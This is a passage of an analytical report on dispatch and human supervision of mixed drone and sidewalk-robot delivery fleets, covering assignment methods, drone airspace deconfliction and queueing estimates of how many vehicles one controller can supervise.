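|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | B | A, then C | 5, 3, 20 |
| Drone's range cut to 5 miles | C | A, then B | 5, 25, 2 |
| Drone grounded | nothing | A, then C | 5, no vehicle, 20 |

Delivery C moves from the robot to the drone and back as the wind gets stronger, although nothing about the delivery itself has changed. Delivery B needs a human courier, or its customer has to wait until a vehicle has recharged.

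In calm weather, having a restaurant employee swap the drone's battery would help more than a better plan. If the swap took five minutes, the drone could deliver C, return for the new battery and deliver B, and the total wait would fall from 28 minutes to 19.

### One central optimiser

A central optimiser applies the method above on a larger scale. It collects every vehicle's position, charge and load limit, and every open order. It rules out impossible pairings of vehicles and orders, scores the remaining plans, and sends out the best one it can find. It repeats the process when something changes.

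Checking every plan soon becomes impossible as a fleet grows. Twenty orders can be assigned to ten vehicles in 10<sup>20</sup> ways, before counting the possible delivery sequences. Planners for large fleets therefore accept a good plan instead of searching for the best one, as the truck-and-drone planner did. *MiKe* (Arrigoni, Attenni and colleagues, 2024) simulated a fleet of identical delivery drones under a central program, which divided the deliveries into roughly equal workloads and then sequenced each drone's deliveries. The last parcel arrived 12% to 38% later than under the best possible plan.

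A plan can also fail while the vehicles are carrying it out. When Arrigoni and colleagues raised the drones' energy use partway through, as bad weather might, one drone that kept to its original route made none of its deliveries and another missed three. In their design, the central program assigns the parcels, but each drone monitors its own energy use and recalculates its route.

When a vehicle drops out, the central program has to reassign its tasks. *Mission Planning and Execution in Heterogeneous Teams of Aerial Robots* (Calvo, Silano and Capitán, 2022) describes a planner that does this for drones helping power-line crews, tested in simulation. Only some of the drones can carry tools to a worker. The planner adds up three penalties for each assignment: how poorly the drone suits the task, how far it must travel, and whether it would have to interrupt another task. A drone that loses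 contact or runs low on battery clears its task list and heads for its charging station, and the planner gives its tasks to the others. A timer keeps the planner from reassigning everything after a brief loss of signal. The crew still chooses the tasks and sets their priorities.

This recovery works less well for deliveries. If an inspection drone fails halfway along a power line, another can inspect the rest, but if a delivery robot fails with a meal inside, somebody has to fetch the meal or the kitchen has to cook it again. A central optimiser can therefore repair its plan easily before pick-up but not afterwards.

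The other weak point is the centre, because if the program stops or the network fails, vehicles can finish the jobs they have but receive no new ones. Calvo and colleagues still favour central planning for teams of limited size, especially where safety rules matter, because the alternatives require more communication between vehicles.

### Vehicles that bid for orders

In an auction, each vehicle calculates its own bid for an order, which could be the number of minutes the order would add to customers' total wait. Reid Smith described the basic procedure for computers sharing work in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). A manager program announces a task, the machines that can do it send bids, and the manager awards the task to the best bidder.

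The manager needs much less information this way. It doesn't need data on how wind affects one maker's drone or how a robot gets across a car park, because each vehicle accounts for such things in its bid. This could suit a platform that uses several companies' vehicles, since the companies may not want to share their data. However, the bids must be accurate and in the same units.

An auction can miss the best plan for the three orders. In calm weather, the drone bids 2 minutes for C and 3 for B, while the robot bids 5 for A, 10 for C and 15 for B. If the manager awards the lowest bid first, the drone wins C. It then has only 4 miles of charge left and can't bid for B, so the robot has to take both A and B. The total wait is 32 minutes instead of 28. Each award looks sensible on its own, but the drone should have taken B, the other light order. A second round in which vehicles could trade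 orders would find the better plan, but it would require more messages and add a short delay.

If a vehicle drops out before pick-up, the manager can auction its orders again without recalculating the other vehicles' work. It must first detect the dropout, but a robot that has lost its connection can't report that it is stuck, so the manager needs a time limit after which it treats silence as failure. If the limit is too short, two vehicles may arrive for the same meal. If the manager itself fails, the auctions stop unless another machine can take over.

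### Policies learned by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which decisions lead to good results. Developers usually begin training it in a simulated city. The program is given the waiting orders and the state of each vehicle, assigns orders to vehicles, and receives a score, such as a penalty for every minute a customer waits. Over many simulated days, it adjusts its choices to improve the total score. The resulting rule, called a policy, turns the current state of the fleet into an assignment.

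The main advantage of a learned policy is that it can account for orders that have not yet arrived. The optimiser in the example used only the three current orders. If long, light orders usually arrive just after noon, a learned policy may reserve the drone's charge for one of them, even though this makes a current customer wait longer. It can also produce decisions quickly, because most of the calculation took place during training.

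Learned dispatch has worked at large scale with human-driven cars. *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Xu, Li, Guan and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that the Chinese platform Didi put into service. The system used past trips to estimate the value of having a driver in a given area at a given time. It added this estimate to the immediate value of each possible trip, and a central optimiser matched drivers with passengers. This combines two of the designs, since the learned part estimates future value and the optimiser makes the assignments.

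A learned policy's response to losing a vehicle depends on its training. If drones often broke down in the simulator, the policy may adapt at once. If they never did, it may hold light orders for a drone that is out of service. A fixed rule can remove grounded vehicles from the policy's options, but the policy may still use the remaining vehicles badly. It is also harder for a person to see why a policy made a poor choice than to find a wrong cost in an optimiser.

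### How DoorDash chooses a vehicle

DoorDash built its dispatch system for human couriers and later added machines. *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) describes the courier version, which works in three steps.

First, the system lists possible offers by finding couriers who are nearby or about to finish a delivery, and other orders that the same courier could collect on the way. Next, learned models predict when the food will be ready, how long each part of the trip will take (including parking), and how likely the courier is to accept. Finally, an optimiser scores the offers and chooses a set for the whole area. It may also wait a few minutes for a better courier, or until the food is nearly ready.

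The optimiser assigns orders to couriers by solving a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, because a courier either gets an order or doesn't. DoorDash found that commercial software did this up to ten times faster than the Hungarian algorithm, a classic method for one-to-one matching. Mixed-integer programming can also give one courier several orders. Prediction errors add up over a long route, so the scoring penalises complicated routes.

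Couriers can still decline an offer, and the system then has to find someone else. A robot can't refuse a job, but it may be unable to take one because it is charging, stuck or barred from a street.

The newer "AI dispatcher", which DoorDash also calls its Autonomous Delivery Platform, sits on top of this system. Its inputs also include the order type, the customer's preferences and the vehicles' locations (Tang and Rege, 2025, *Engineering Autonomy for Local Commerce*). The platform has to evaluate each order using all these inputs in no more than a tenth of a second. For drones, it also factors in flight range and the availability of other options, according to Browning.

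DoorDash's slides give a rough first filter:

| Vehicle | Trip length | Load | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk robot | under 2 miles, in dense areas | not given | at the sidewalk near the door |
| Dot | under 5 miles | up to 30 pounds | at the sidewalk or curb near the door |
| Drone | under 5 miles | under 5 pounds | by a runner or an automatic loader |

A two-pound meal going one mile passes all three tests, so the platform has to decide by speed, cost and availability. DoorDash's published descriptions list these factors but don't explain how much each one counts, or whether the platform picks the type of vehicle first or compares every courier and machine at once. In the three-order example, choosing the vehicle type first and sending every light order by drone would have given the drone more miles than its battery could cover.

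The weight check may also come late, because the restaurant can't weigh the order until it is packed. If the bag is heavier than expected, the platform has to find another vehicle while the meal cools.

Delivery times fit DoorDash's view that getting orders out of the kitchen is the harder part. DoorDash estimates that its drone deliveries took 25 minutes on average in 2025, while Browning reports flights of under five minutes in early tests of the company's own drone. The figures come from different aircraft, and the tests covered only short trips. But if the flight times were roughly similar, most of the 25 minutes passed before take-off.

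In September 2025, Tang and Rege described the platform as in its "early days", with large technical problems still unsolved. One is predicting arrival times, which was already difficult with couriers alone. DoorDash has since said that Dot could carry a high-single-digit percentage of orders in its largest test market by the end of 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *DoorDash*.

### Language models as planners

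All these systems need someone to express the goal as numbers, whereas a person can describe a task to a language model in ordinary words. In *COHERENT* (2025), Liu, Tang, Wang and colleagues used one language model to divide long tasks among drones, robot dogs and robot arms. Each robot had its own model, which chose an action or reported that the robot couldn't do its part, and the first model then changed the plan. The system completed more of the 100 tasks in their simulated benchmark than earlier methods did.

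In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), Cladera, Ravichandran, Hughes and colleagues tested a real drone and wheeled robot outdoors. The vehicles built maps and shared them whenever they had a connection, and a language model used the maps to plan. The team demonstrated seven different missions, some with routes on the scale of a kilometre. The missions involved finding and reaching places, without parcels or customers, and seven are too few to estimate how often such a planner would fail in daily service.

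A plan can also read well but break the hard limits of delivery. In the example, "The drone takes C and then B" leaves the drone without power two miles from the restaurant. It would be safer for the language model to translate a person's request and leave the assignment to an optimiser that checks weight and charge.

### Keeping drones apart

A dispatcher has access only to its own fleet's plans. Sidewalk robots from different companies can detect each other and stop, but two drones approaching at 65 mph have much less time to react. Drone companies therefore compare their routes before take-off, a step called strategic deconfliction.

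Staff at drone companies used to call or text one another sometimes about nearby flights, according to The Robot Report's *FAA allows Wing and Zipline to take BVLOS flights over Dallas* (2024). UTM software now exchanges flight plans automatically, using common rules from ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability*, a technical standard meant for use worldwide.

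Before a flight, the company's software describes the route as a chain of blocks of airspace, each reserved for a short period. It then looks up other companies' reservations in the area. Two plans conflict if they use the same space at the same time, so paths can cross on the map if the drones pass at different heights or several minutes apart. If two plans conflict, the software that submitted the later one changes the route, height or take-off time and checks again.

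In *An Efficient Strategic Deconfliction Algorithm for Large-Scale UAS Traffic Management*, Sacharny proposes a network of one-way air lanes in which software can quickly find every permitted launch time. For example, if one drone has reserved a crossing point from 12:03:00 to 12:03:40, and a second drone would reach that point 90 seconds after launch and need it for 20 seconds, the second drone can launch by 12:01:10 or wait until 12:02:10. If it asked to leave at 12:01:30, it would wait 40 seconds.

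A forty-second delay is small for a single flight, but in a relay with a robot it uses up a third of the two minutes of spare time in the earlier handoff timetable. The delay must therefore be reported to the dispatch program.

This check is limited because ASTM bases the standard's safety case only on separating plans before take-off, and a drone blown off its route is no longer following its plan. The system measures how well flights as a group keep to their reserved airspace, but this doesn't steer one drone away from another. Commercial UAV News describes a second layer in the FAA's model, for coordinating changes during flight. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about the balance between planning ahead and separating aircraft in the air.

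Fairness is another open problem. If the first flight plan filed keeps its airspace, a company that files early and often may crowd out a competitor. In Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, a leader of the group that wrote the standard said negotiation over airspace and rules for priority flights would come in later versions.

### The shared airspace around Dallas

The first large American test of this system began near Dallas, where several drone companies wanted to serve the same suburbs. In July 2024 the FAA (2024) authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver in the same airspace without visual observers, using UTM to keep their drones apart. The drones had to stay below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft. An FAA official said this was the first time the agency had recognised a third party to manage encounters between drones (AviationPros, *FAA OKs Drone Flights Without Observers in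 Dallas Area*, 2024).

People did much of the work that made the automatic exchange possible. According to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a summary of a Virginia Tech report, the companies agreed on how to share data and govern the system, and tested it in simulation before live flights. Five companies joined at first, and by January 2026 the FAA's programme had 17 members, counting both drone companies and UTM suppliers.

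The drone company Flytrex announced in June 2026 that it had reached nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other companies. That figure is in the headline of its press release, sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), but the text reports about 8,000 flights by Flytrex and Wing over January and February together, an average of 4,000 a month. Both figures could be right, because daily flights more than tripled between those two months. If both months had the same number of flying days, February would have had about 6,000 flights, and growth could have brought the monthly total close to 10,000 by June. However, the release doesn't include a count for any month after February.

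Those 8,000 flights took place around two towns, Little Elm and Wylie. In Wylie, a Wing base is only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. Flytrex reports that the software resolved every conflict between plans and that there were no airspace conflicts. This is good evidence that two competitors can exchange plans every day at this scale, but weaker evidence that doing so prevents collisions, since many of the flights would never have come near each other anyway. Flytrex doesn't report how many flights the software delayed or rerouted, or how close the drones came to each other in the air.

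Reinaldo Negron, Wing's head of UTM, gives a much larger number in *Scaling up drone operations*, published by CANSO, an association of air traffic control organisations. He says there are 100,000 overlapping drone flights a month in the United States. The same article reports 500,000 flights with UTM support in the first five months of 2026, which gives the same monthly average. Negron's number therefore probably includes every flight that used the system, whether or not another company's drone was nearby.

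At these volumes, people can't compare flight plans one by one. CANSO notes that a pilot or flight coordinator has usually taken part at first, but expects most systems to become fully automatic as traffic grows. The remote pilot still decides whether conditions are safe enough to launch. These flights involved only drones, and UTM has no equivalent for sidewalk robots, so a mixed fleet's own dispatch program has to coordinate the drone's reserved take-off time with the robot's arrival.

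## How many vehicles one person can supervise

A controller handles the cases that dispatch and traffic software cannot, such as a robot stuck at a barrier, a drone reporting a fault or a change in the weather. The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on how often these cases come up and how long each one takes. Published figures range from three vehicles to more than 100. They come from simulations, a military exercise and drone-only fleets, and often measure different things.

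### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working at an acceptable standard. Researchers studying ground robots proposed a formula for it in 2003, and Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain it with a timeline. A robot works alone until its performance drops below a set standard, a period called the neglect time. A person then spends some time putting it right, the interaction time, and the cycle begins again. While the first robot works alone, the person can attend to others, each of which takes up one interaction time. The number of robots that fit into one cycle is therefore:

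fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a delivery drone needs 30 seconds of attention once an hour. Its cycle lasts 3,600 seconds, so its fan-out is 3,600 ÷ 30 = 120. A sidewalk robot that needs 60 seconds twice an hour has a cycle of 1,800 seconds and a fan-out of 30. (These rates are illustrative.)

The formula assumes identical vehicles, but the arithmetic extends easily to a mixed fleet. Each drone takes up 1/120 of the controller's time and each robot 1/30. Twenty drones and ten robots take up 20/120 + 10/30, or half, of the controller's time. This share is the controller's utilisation, and it would reach 100% with 25 robots instead of ten.

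Nobody should staff a control room for 100% utilisation, because the controller would have to work every second of the hour and the vehicles would have to ask for help one after another, without gaps or overlaps. As Nehme and Cummings note, the formula assumes that no vehicle waits, that the controller is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and that the controller always picks the right vehicle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation. Under that limit, a controller with 20 drones can also supervise 16 robots, not 25.

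The result also depends on what the operating company finds acceptable. If a robot is allowed to wait five minutes to see whether a blocked path clears, it will call for help less often and fan-out will rise, but some meals will arrive later.

### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a second vehicle that needs help has to wait. A vehicle also waits if the controller hasn't noticed its problem. Cummings and Mitchell added both delays to the formula:

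fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The robot in the example works alone for 1,740 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of help. If it also spends 30 seconds in a queue and 90 seconds with a problem that nobody has noticed, its fan-out falls from 30 to 1,740 ÷ 180 + 1, or just under 11. This happens because each robot spends more of its time standing still, even though the controller is no busier than before.

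To measure real waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four identical military drones in a simulation. The drones flew their own routes to targets, and the person changed the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one half-hour session and 13 in another. Three people used each of four displays. The simplest was a table of times. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list.

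Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, and queues for much less. When Cummings and Mitchell put the busier session's waits into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

One of the displays, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, seems to have made things worse. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. A delivery company that gives its controllers a forecast of the lunchtime rush could have the same problem.

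The exact percentages are uncertain because each display was tested with three people, and bombing missions are very different from deliveries. Still, the size of the drop suggests that a staffing plan based only on the length of each intervention could be too optimistic by half or more. Cummings and Mitchell present their corrected figure as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

The correction is also partly circular, because calculating the number of vehicles requires a waiting time that itself depends on the number of vehicles. Waits measured with four drones do not apply to a fleet of 30.

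### Drones and robots in one queue

A queueing model uses how often vehicles need help, and how long each problem takes to handle, to calculate how long they wait. Nehme and Cummings treat the controller as a single server, who helps one vehicle at a time. Vehicles call at random times, wait their turn and leave the queue once the controller has dealt with them. A mixed fleet complicates the model because each type of vehicle has its own call rate and handling time, and the controller must decide which type to help first. The controller also needs time to work out what is going on when moving from one type of problem to another.

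The number also depends on the controller's habits. Some controllers intervene when a vehicle is doing fine, or plan a route by hand when software could do it, which takes time away from the other vehicles. Some mentally group vehicles by area or type to make them easier to follow.

For a single queue with random calls, a standard result called the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait:

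average wait = calls per second × average of (handling time)² ÷ (2 × (1 − utilisation))

The squared term reflects the two ways that long calls increase waiting. Another vehicle is more likely to need help while the supervisor is handling a long call than a short one, and it then has longer to wait.

The same 20 drones and ten robots make 40 calls an hour, half lasting 30 seconds and half lasting 60. The average squared handling time is (900 + 3,600) ÷ 2 = 2,250. Utilisation is 0.5, so the average wait is 40/3,600 × 2,250 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 25 seconds. The table compares this fleet with a larger one and adds 15 seconds of switching time to every call.

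| Fleet | Utilisation | Average wait, first come first served | Drones' wait if drones go first | Robots' wait if drones go first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drones, 10 robots | 0.50 | 25 s | 15 s | 30 s |
| 20 drones, 20 robots | 0.83 | 135 s | 27 s | 162 s |
| 20 drones, 10 robots, switching cost | 0.67 | 64 s | 28 s | 85 s |
| 20 drones, 20 robots, switching cost | 1.08 | grows without limit | 45 s | grows without limit |

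Adding ten robots increases the controller's work by two-thirds but makes the average wait more than five times as long. A busy controller has little free time to clear a backlog, so delays accumulate. Trivial waits in a test with ten robots would therefore be a poor guide to the waits with 20.

The 15-second switching time more than doubles the wait in the original fleet. In the larger fleet, it raises the workload to 65 minutes per hour, which is more than one person can handle. Adding it to every call is somewhat pessimistic, since the supervisor might not need to reorient between two robot calls in a row. On the other hand, 15 seconds may be too little for someone switching from a weather map to a street scene.

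Giving drones priority is probably a good trade in a mixed fleet, because a hovering drone uses up its battery while it waits. With 20 robots and no time lost switching between vehicles, this priority cuts the drones' average wait from 135 seconds to 27, while the robots' wait rises only from 135 to 162. But the order should depend on the problem as well as the vehicle, so a robot stuck in the middle of a crossing should come before a drone with a minor problem.

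The mixture of call lengths adds little to the average wait in the original fleet, which would fall only from 25 seconds to 22.5 if every call took 45 seconds. But if drone calls took 10 seconds and robot calls 80, the wait would rise to 36 seconds, even though the average call would still last 45. Real calls of one type also vary, from a quick glance to a long rescue. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, found a similar pattern with a more detailed simulation, in which waits got worse once handling times varied by more than 40%.

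Nehme's simulation also included the controller's attention and several ways of choosing the next vehicle. It matched data from people supervising simulated mixed teams online, and Nehme used it to identify design changes that could cut average waits by 30%. Nehme tested some of these changes in further experiments with people, which confirmed the predicted benefit. These results make the approach more credible than the simple formula, although the experiments did not involve delivery vehicles or professional controllers working full shifts.

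The earlier simulation by Nehme and Cummings suggests that mixed fleets are not always harder to supervise. Replacing some vehicles with another type could improve performance if the new vehicles needed less of the controller's time. In the worked example, replacing ten robots with ten drones would reduce the controller's work.

A company can also reduce waits by making calls less frequent or shorter. With 20 drones and 20 robots, halving the number of robot calls would cut the average wait from 135 seconds to 25. Halving their length instead would cut it to 15, because short calls hold up the queue less. Better navigation software would prevent calls, while a clearer camera view or a suggested path would shorten them.

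Vehicles may be able to prevent some calls to supervisors by cooperating. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) analysed driverless cars merging onto a highway, with a remote supervisor taking over whenever a collision was possible. When the cars shared their plans and made room for one another, the need for supervisors fell by orders of magnitude, and each supervisor could cover more cars as driverless cars became more common. This is a mathematical result about cars, not delivery vehicles, and it may apply less to sidewalk robots because they mostly have to make room for pedestrians, who don't share their plans.

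All these calculations assume that vehicles call independently of one another, so the results are least reliable during a storm or network failure, when many vehicles may call at once.

### The Oregon State–Wing study

Wing's drones rarely need individual help, so their pilots mainly have to monitor them. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether monitoring becomes harder as the number of drones rises. PIC stands for pilot in command, here the remote pilot. The study used Wing's pilots, control screens and delivery simulator at a Wing training site. The simulated fleet contained only drones.

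Seven pilots took part, but the researchers discarded one pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. The remaining six had spent an average of about three years supervising drones. Each worked two one-hour trials on the same day, covering a simulated area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth.

In the first trial, three pilots had drones flying from ten launch sites, and the other three had 24 sites. In the second trial, all six had 24 sites and many more drones. The pilots watched one screen showing Wing's drones and another showing crewed aircraft, and they also had a weather report and a message window. Every trial had the same six ten-minute blocks. Three were routine, one had a single crewed aircraft flying close to the drones, one had two, and the last had bad weather. The pilots were expected to continue deliveries when the aircraft appeared but pause them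 for the bad weather.

The researchers estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech, arm muscle activity and background noise. An algorithm turned the readings into a score from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more meant overload, and scores below 20 meant the pilot had too little to do. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered questions about the situation.

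| | 10 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own workload rating | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions, and average scores never came near overload. The only reliable effect of having more drones was a very small rise in workload, mostly late in the block with two crewed aircraft. Pilots used the mouse and reference material less in the second trial, averaging 206 actions compared with 263 in the first.

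An average of 76 drones were in the air during the busy trial, but the number fell from about 90 in the first week of the study to about 62 in the second. The researchers could not find the cause. Workload was similar in both weeks, which gives some support to the main result.

### A model that predicted overload

Before analysing the sensors, it helps to know what the researchers expected. Their modelling software normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone, so three times as many drones would mean three times the monitoring work. Adams and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because a person scans a screen full of drones without studying each one. They used a logarithmic formula instead:

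w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload from monitoring, n is the number of drones, and a is the workload from monitoring one drone. The natural logarithm, ln n, grows more slowly as n rises, and r sets how strongly it affects w. Adams and colleagues set r at 0.5, drawing on earlier research projects, including the military trial described below.

With 30 drones, ln 30 is about 3.40, so w = a(1 + 0.5 × 3.40) = 2.70a. With 90 drones, ln 90 is about 4.50, so w = 3.25a. Tripling the fleet raises workload by only 20%. Each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.35a, so going from 45 drones to 90 adds as much workload as going from one to two.

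Even with this gentle curve, the predictions were far above the measurements. The full model, which included the aircraft, the weather and the researchers' questions, predicted an average workload of 78 with fewer drones and 92 with more. Both are well into overload, whereas the sensors gave about 29 in every condition. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to the modelling tool and the lack of good models for delivery work. The pilots also rated their own workload as low, which supports this explanation. But the sensor score is itself an algorithm's estimate of effort, so the roughly threefold gap leaves some doubt about both scales.

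The formula's shape may be right even if its starting level is wrong. A 20% rise on a base of 29 would be only about six points, less than the typical spread of scores within each trial. Six pilots are too few to rule out a rise of that size, particularly if practice was lowering their workload at the same time.

### Does the study "debunk" the older theory?

Adams and colleagues say their results "debunk" the traditional theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Six people are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Each of the two low-traffic conditions had only three pilots, so a real but modest effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

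Another problem is that the busy trial always came second, after the pilots had spent an hour learning what the study involved. Several said they had felt busier at the start because they didn't know what to expect. Familiarity may therefore have hidden some extra effort caused by the larger number of drones. Starting half the pilots with the busy trial would have helped separate the two effects.

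Wing was also a partner in the study. It supplied the pilots, the simulator and staff who helped run the trials, and it benefits if regulators accept more drones per pilot. That is a reason for people with less at stake to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the data wrong, and the report is open about its methods and awkward details.

The situation questions were easy to answer correctly in the routine blocks, so the high scores offer only limited reassurance. Naming any aircraft on the screen counted as correct for one question, and "no" was the right answer to the other two. The weather change was a harder test. In their first trial, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries about two minutes after the weather report changed. The pilots did better in their second trial, when they had already seen one such change. The slow responses show that a pilot can miss a warning even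 with a normal workload score. They occurred with about 30 drones, so they are not evidence that larger numbers cause trouble.

The main problem with the word "debunk" is that the fan-out formula would predict this result. In the formula, the number of vehicles matters in proportion to how often each one needs a person, so extra vehicles need not add much work. In the trial, the drones planned and flew their own deliveries, and the pilot's main decision was whether to pause the whole system, which took one command whether there were 30 drones or 90. Pilots can also order drones to land, but the study left that out.

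The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. About 49% of pilots' glances were at the display showing crewed aircraft, and 21% were at Wing's own display. Much of their work was therefore watching the airspace, where the weather and helicopter traffic don't depend on how many delivery drones are flying.

It makes sense to separate this shared work from the calls made by individual vehicles:

utilisation = shared work + number of vehicles × calls per vehicle × time per call

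With several vehicle types, the second part is the total across all types. It was close to zero in the Wing trial, but sidewalk robots would make it much larger. If watching the weather and airspace takes 12 minutes of every hour, the utilisation of the controller with 20 drones and ten robots rises from 50% to 70%, the level above which performance tends to suffer. Ten more drones would add five minutes of work an hour, while ten more robots would add 20.

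The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that trained pilots can monitor several dozen highly automated drones in routine conditions without appearing overloaded. The first phase deliberately tested factors that Adams and colleagues expected to have little effect. They planned a second phase to vary the factors they expected to matter, including the size of the area, the density of drones in it and how much its terrain varies. Those results would be more useful for setting limits.

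### One commander and 100 military robots

The largest field test of a truly mixed group was military. In its OFFSET programme, DARPA, the American defence research agency, sent small drones and wheeled robots through mock towns to search buildings and find targets. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the commanders' workload during the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021 and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

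Two commanders mostly took turns, each wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Both had helped develop the system and had used it for years. Adams and colleagues collected data during 12 shifts. Because of rain, four of these were held in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles.

In the measured shifts, one person supervised more than 100 vehicles only if simulated ones count. On the day when visitors came to watch, one commander had 91 real vehicles available, 81 aerial and ten ground. The team later added 30 simulated ones, and the commander sent out 103 different vehicles over the shift, though not all at once. On the last day the team set out 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared them. The commander used the same controls for real and simulated vehicles, but high winds brought down several real drones, which couldn't happen to simulated ones.

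The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions, but their workload crossed the overload threshold in eight of the 12 shifts. Overload was usually brief and appeared in about 3% of the 12,181 estimates, but those estimates were clustered. During the 35 minutes when visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The longest continuous period of overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, while the commander was trying to issue orders during network trouble. An average over a whole shift would not show these periods, which may be when a mistake is most likely.

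The workload scores are rougher than in the Wing study. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. The noise meter kept failing, and stress seems to have raised some of the physical scores. The 3% figure therefore suggests that overload was occasional, but it is not a precise rate.

Counting only the supervisor also leaves out much of the team. Others changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and watched for danger on the ground. Someone else set up the program that passed orders to the vehicles. A delivery company would have to pay the equivalent staff too, even if only one person sat at the control desk.

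*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team's system, which was designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

### Group orders and single parcels

The commanders could handle so many vehicles because they rarely had to control them one by one. A commander could point to a building and order a search. Software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own path. Before a mission, the team prepared plans that could send out dozens of vehicles at the press of a virtual button. If vehicles got in each other's way, they first tried to resolve the conflict themselves.

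The work became much harder when the automatic choice of vehicles could not be trusted. One commander told Adams and colleagues of feeling "red lined" in this situation. On one shift, real and simulated drones were mixed in the staging area, and the commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered people nearby. Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles increased their workload.

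Delivery resembles the easy part of this work in that the dispatch program chooses the vehicle instead of the controller, and stopping all launches because of a storm is a group order. But the controller has to handle exceptions individually. A commander can often send another drone to replace one that fails, but a stuck delivery robot still has the customer's meal inside. Stuck robots also face different streets, obstacles and pedestrians, so one instruction won't work for ten of them.

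The mock town was also closed to the public, so a commander could leave a disabled robot where it was until there was time to deal with it. A delivery robot left in a doorway could block someone in a wheelchair. OFFSET shows that one person can direct a large mixed group towards a common goal, but it gives little indication of how many separate deliveries that person could rescue in an hour.

### Permitted and actual numbers

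Under US rules for small drones, a person needs a waiver to fly or observe more than one at a time, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes engineering and operations. Companies that want a higher ratio of drones to people need permission that covers their own aircraft and procedures.

Flytrex's figure is ten drones per controller. In 2026 NASA and Wisk, which is developing pilotless air taxis, tested an arrangement with three aircraft per person. An air taxi carries passengers and is much larger than a delivery drone, so a mistake could do far more harm. The Wing study simulated an area with more launch sites and more drones in the air than its pilots handled in their normal work in early 2024, so even its lighter trials do not describe an ordinary shift from that time.

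These ratios are hard to compare because the vehicles a person "supervises" can mean the whole fleet or only those in use. In Wing's busy trial, the fleet had 446 drones, with an average of 76 and a maximum of 96 in the air at once. A company could describe this as one pilot for 76 drones or one pilot for 446. The number in the air is a better guide to the pilot's work, because a drone on its charging pad seldom needs watching. For sidewalk robots, the number of calls per hour would be an even better guide.

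A limit on drones also doesn't determine how many vehicles a controller can supervise in a mixed fleet. Suppose a controller may supervise ten drones and wants to stay below 70% utilisation, or 42 minutes of work an hour. Watching the weather and airspace takes 12 minutes, as before, and the drones' calls take 5. That leaves 25 minutes, enough for 12 robots that each need two minutes an hour. If switching to each call takes another 15 seconds, there is time for only nine robots.

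## Whether a supervisor notices and handles failures

A controller below 70% utilisation has spare minutes in every hour, but a vehicle may need help while the controller is busy. Even an idle controller may miss the problem or understand it too late. A staffing ratio therefore shows whether someone has time to help over an hour, but not whether the help will come soon enough.

### The steps of a useful intervention

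To prevent harm, a controller has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in time. The table gives illustrative times for two cases. In the first, a drone 60 metres up is sinking at 2 metres per second, so it will hit the ground in 30 seconds. In the second, a sidewalk robot has stopped on a street crossing, 6 metres from the curb, and traffic will get a green light in 40 seconds.

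| Step | Drone losing height | Robot on a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s to hear the alarm and find the drone on the map | 5 s to see the call and open it |
| Understand | 10 s to compare height, speed and battery readings | 15 s to load the video and look for traffic |
| Choose | 5 s to decide between climbing and landing | 5 s to decide between going on and turning back |
| Act | 2 s to send the command | 2 s to send the command and 4 s to drive clear |
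| Total | 22 s | 31 s |
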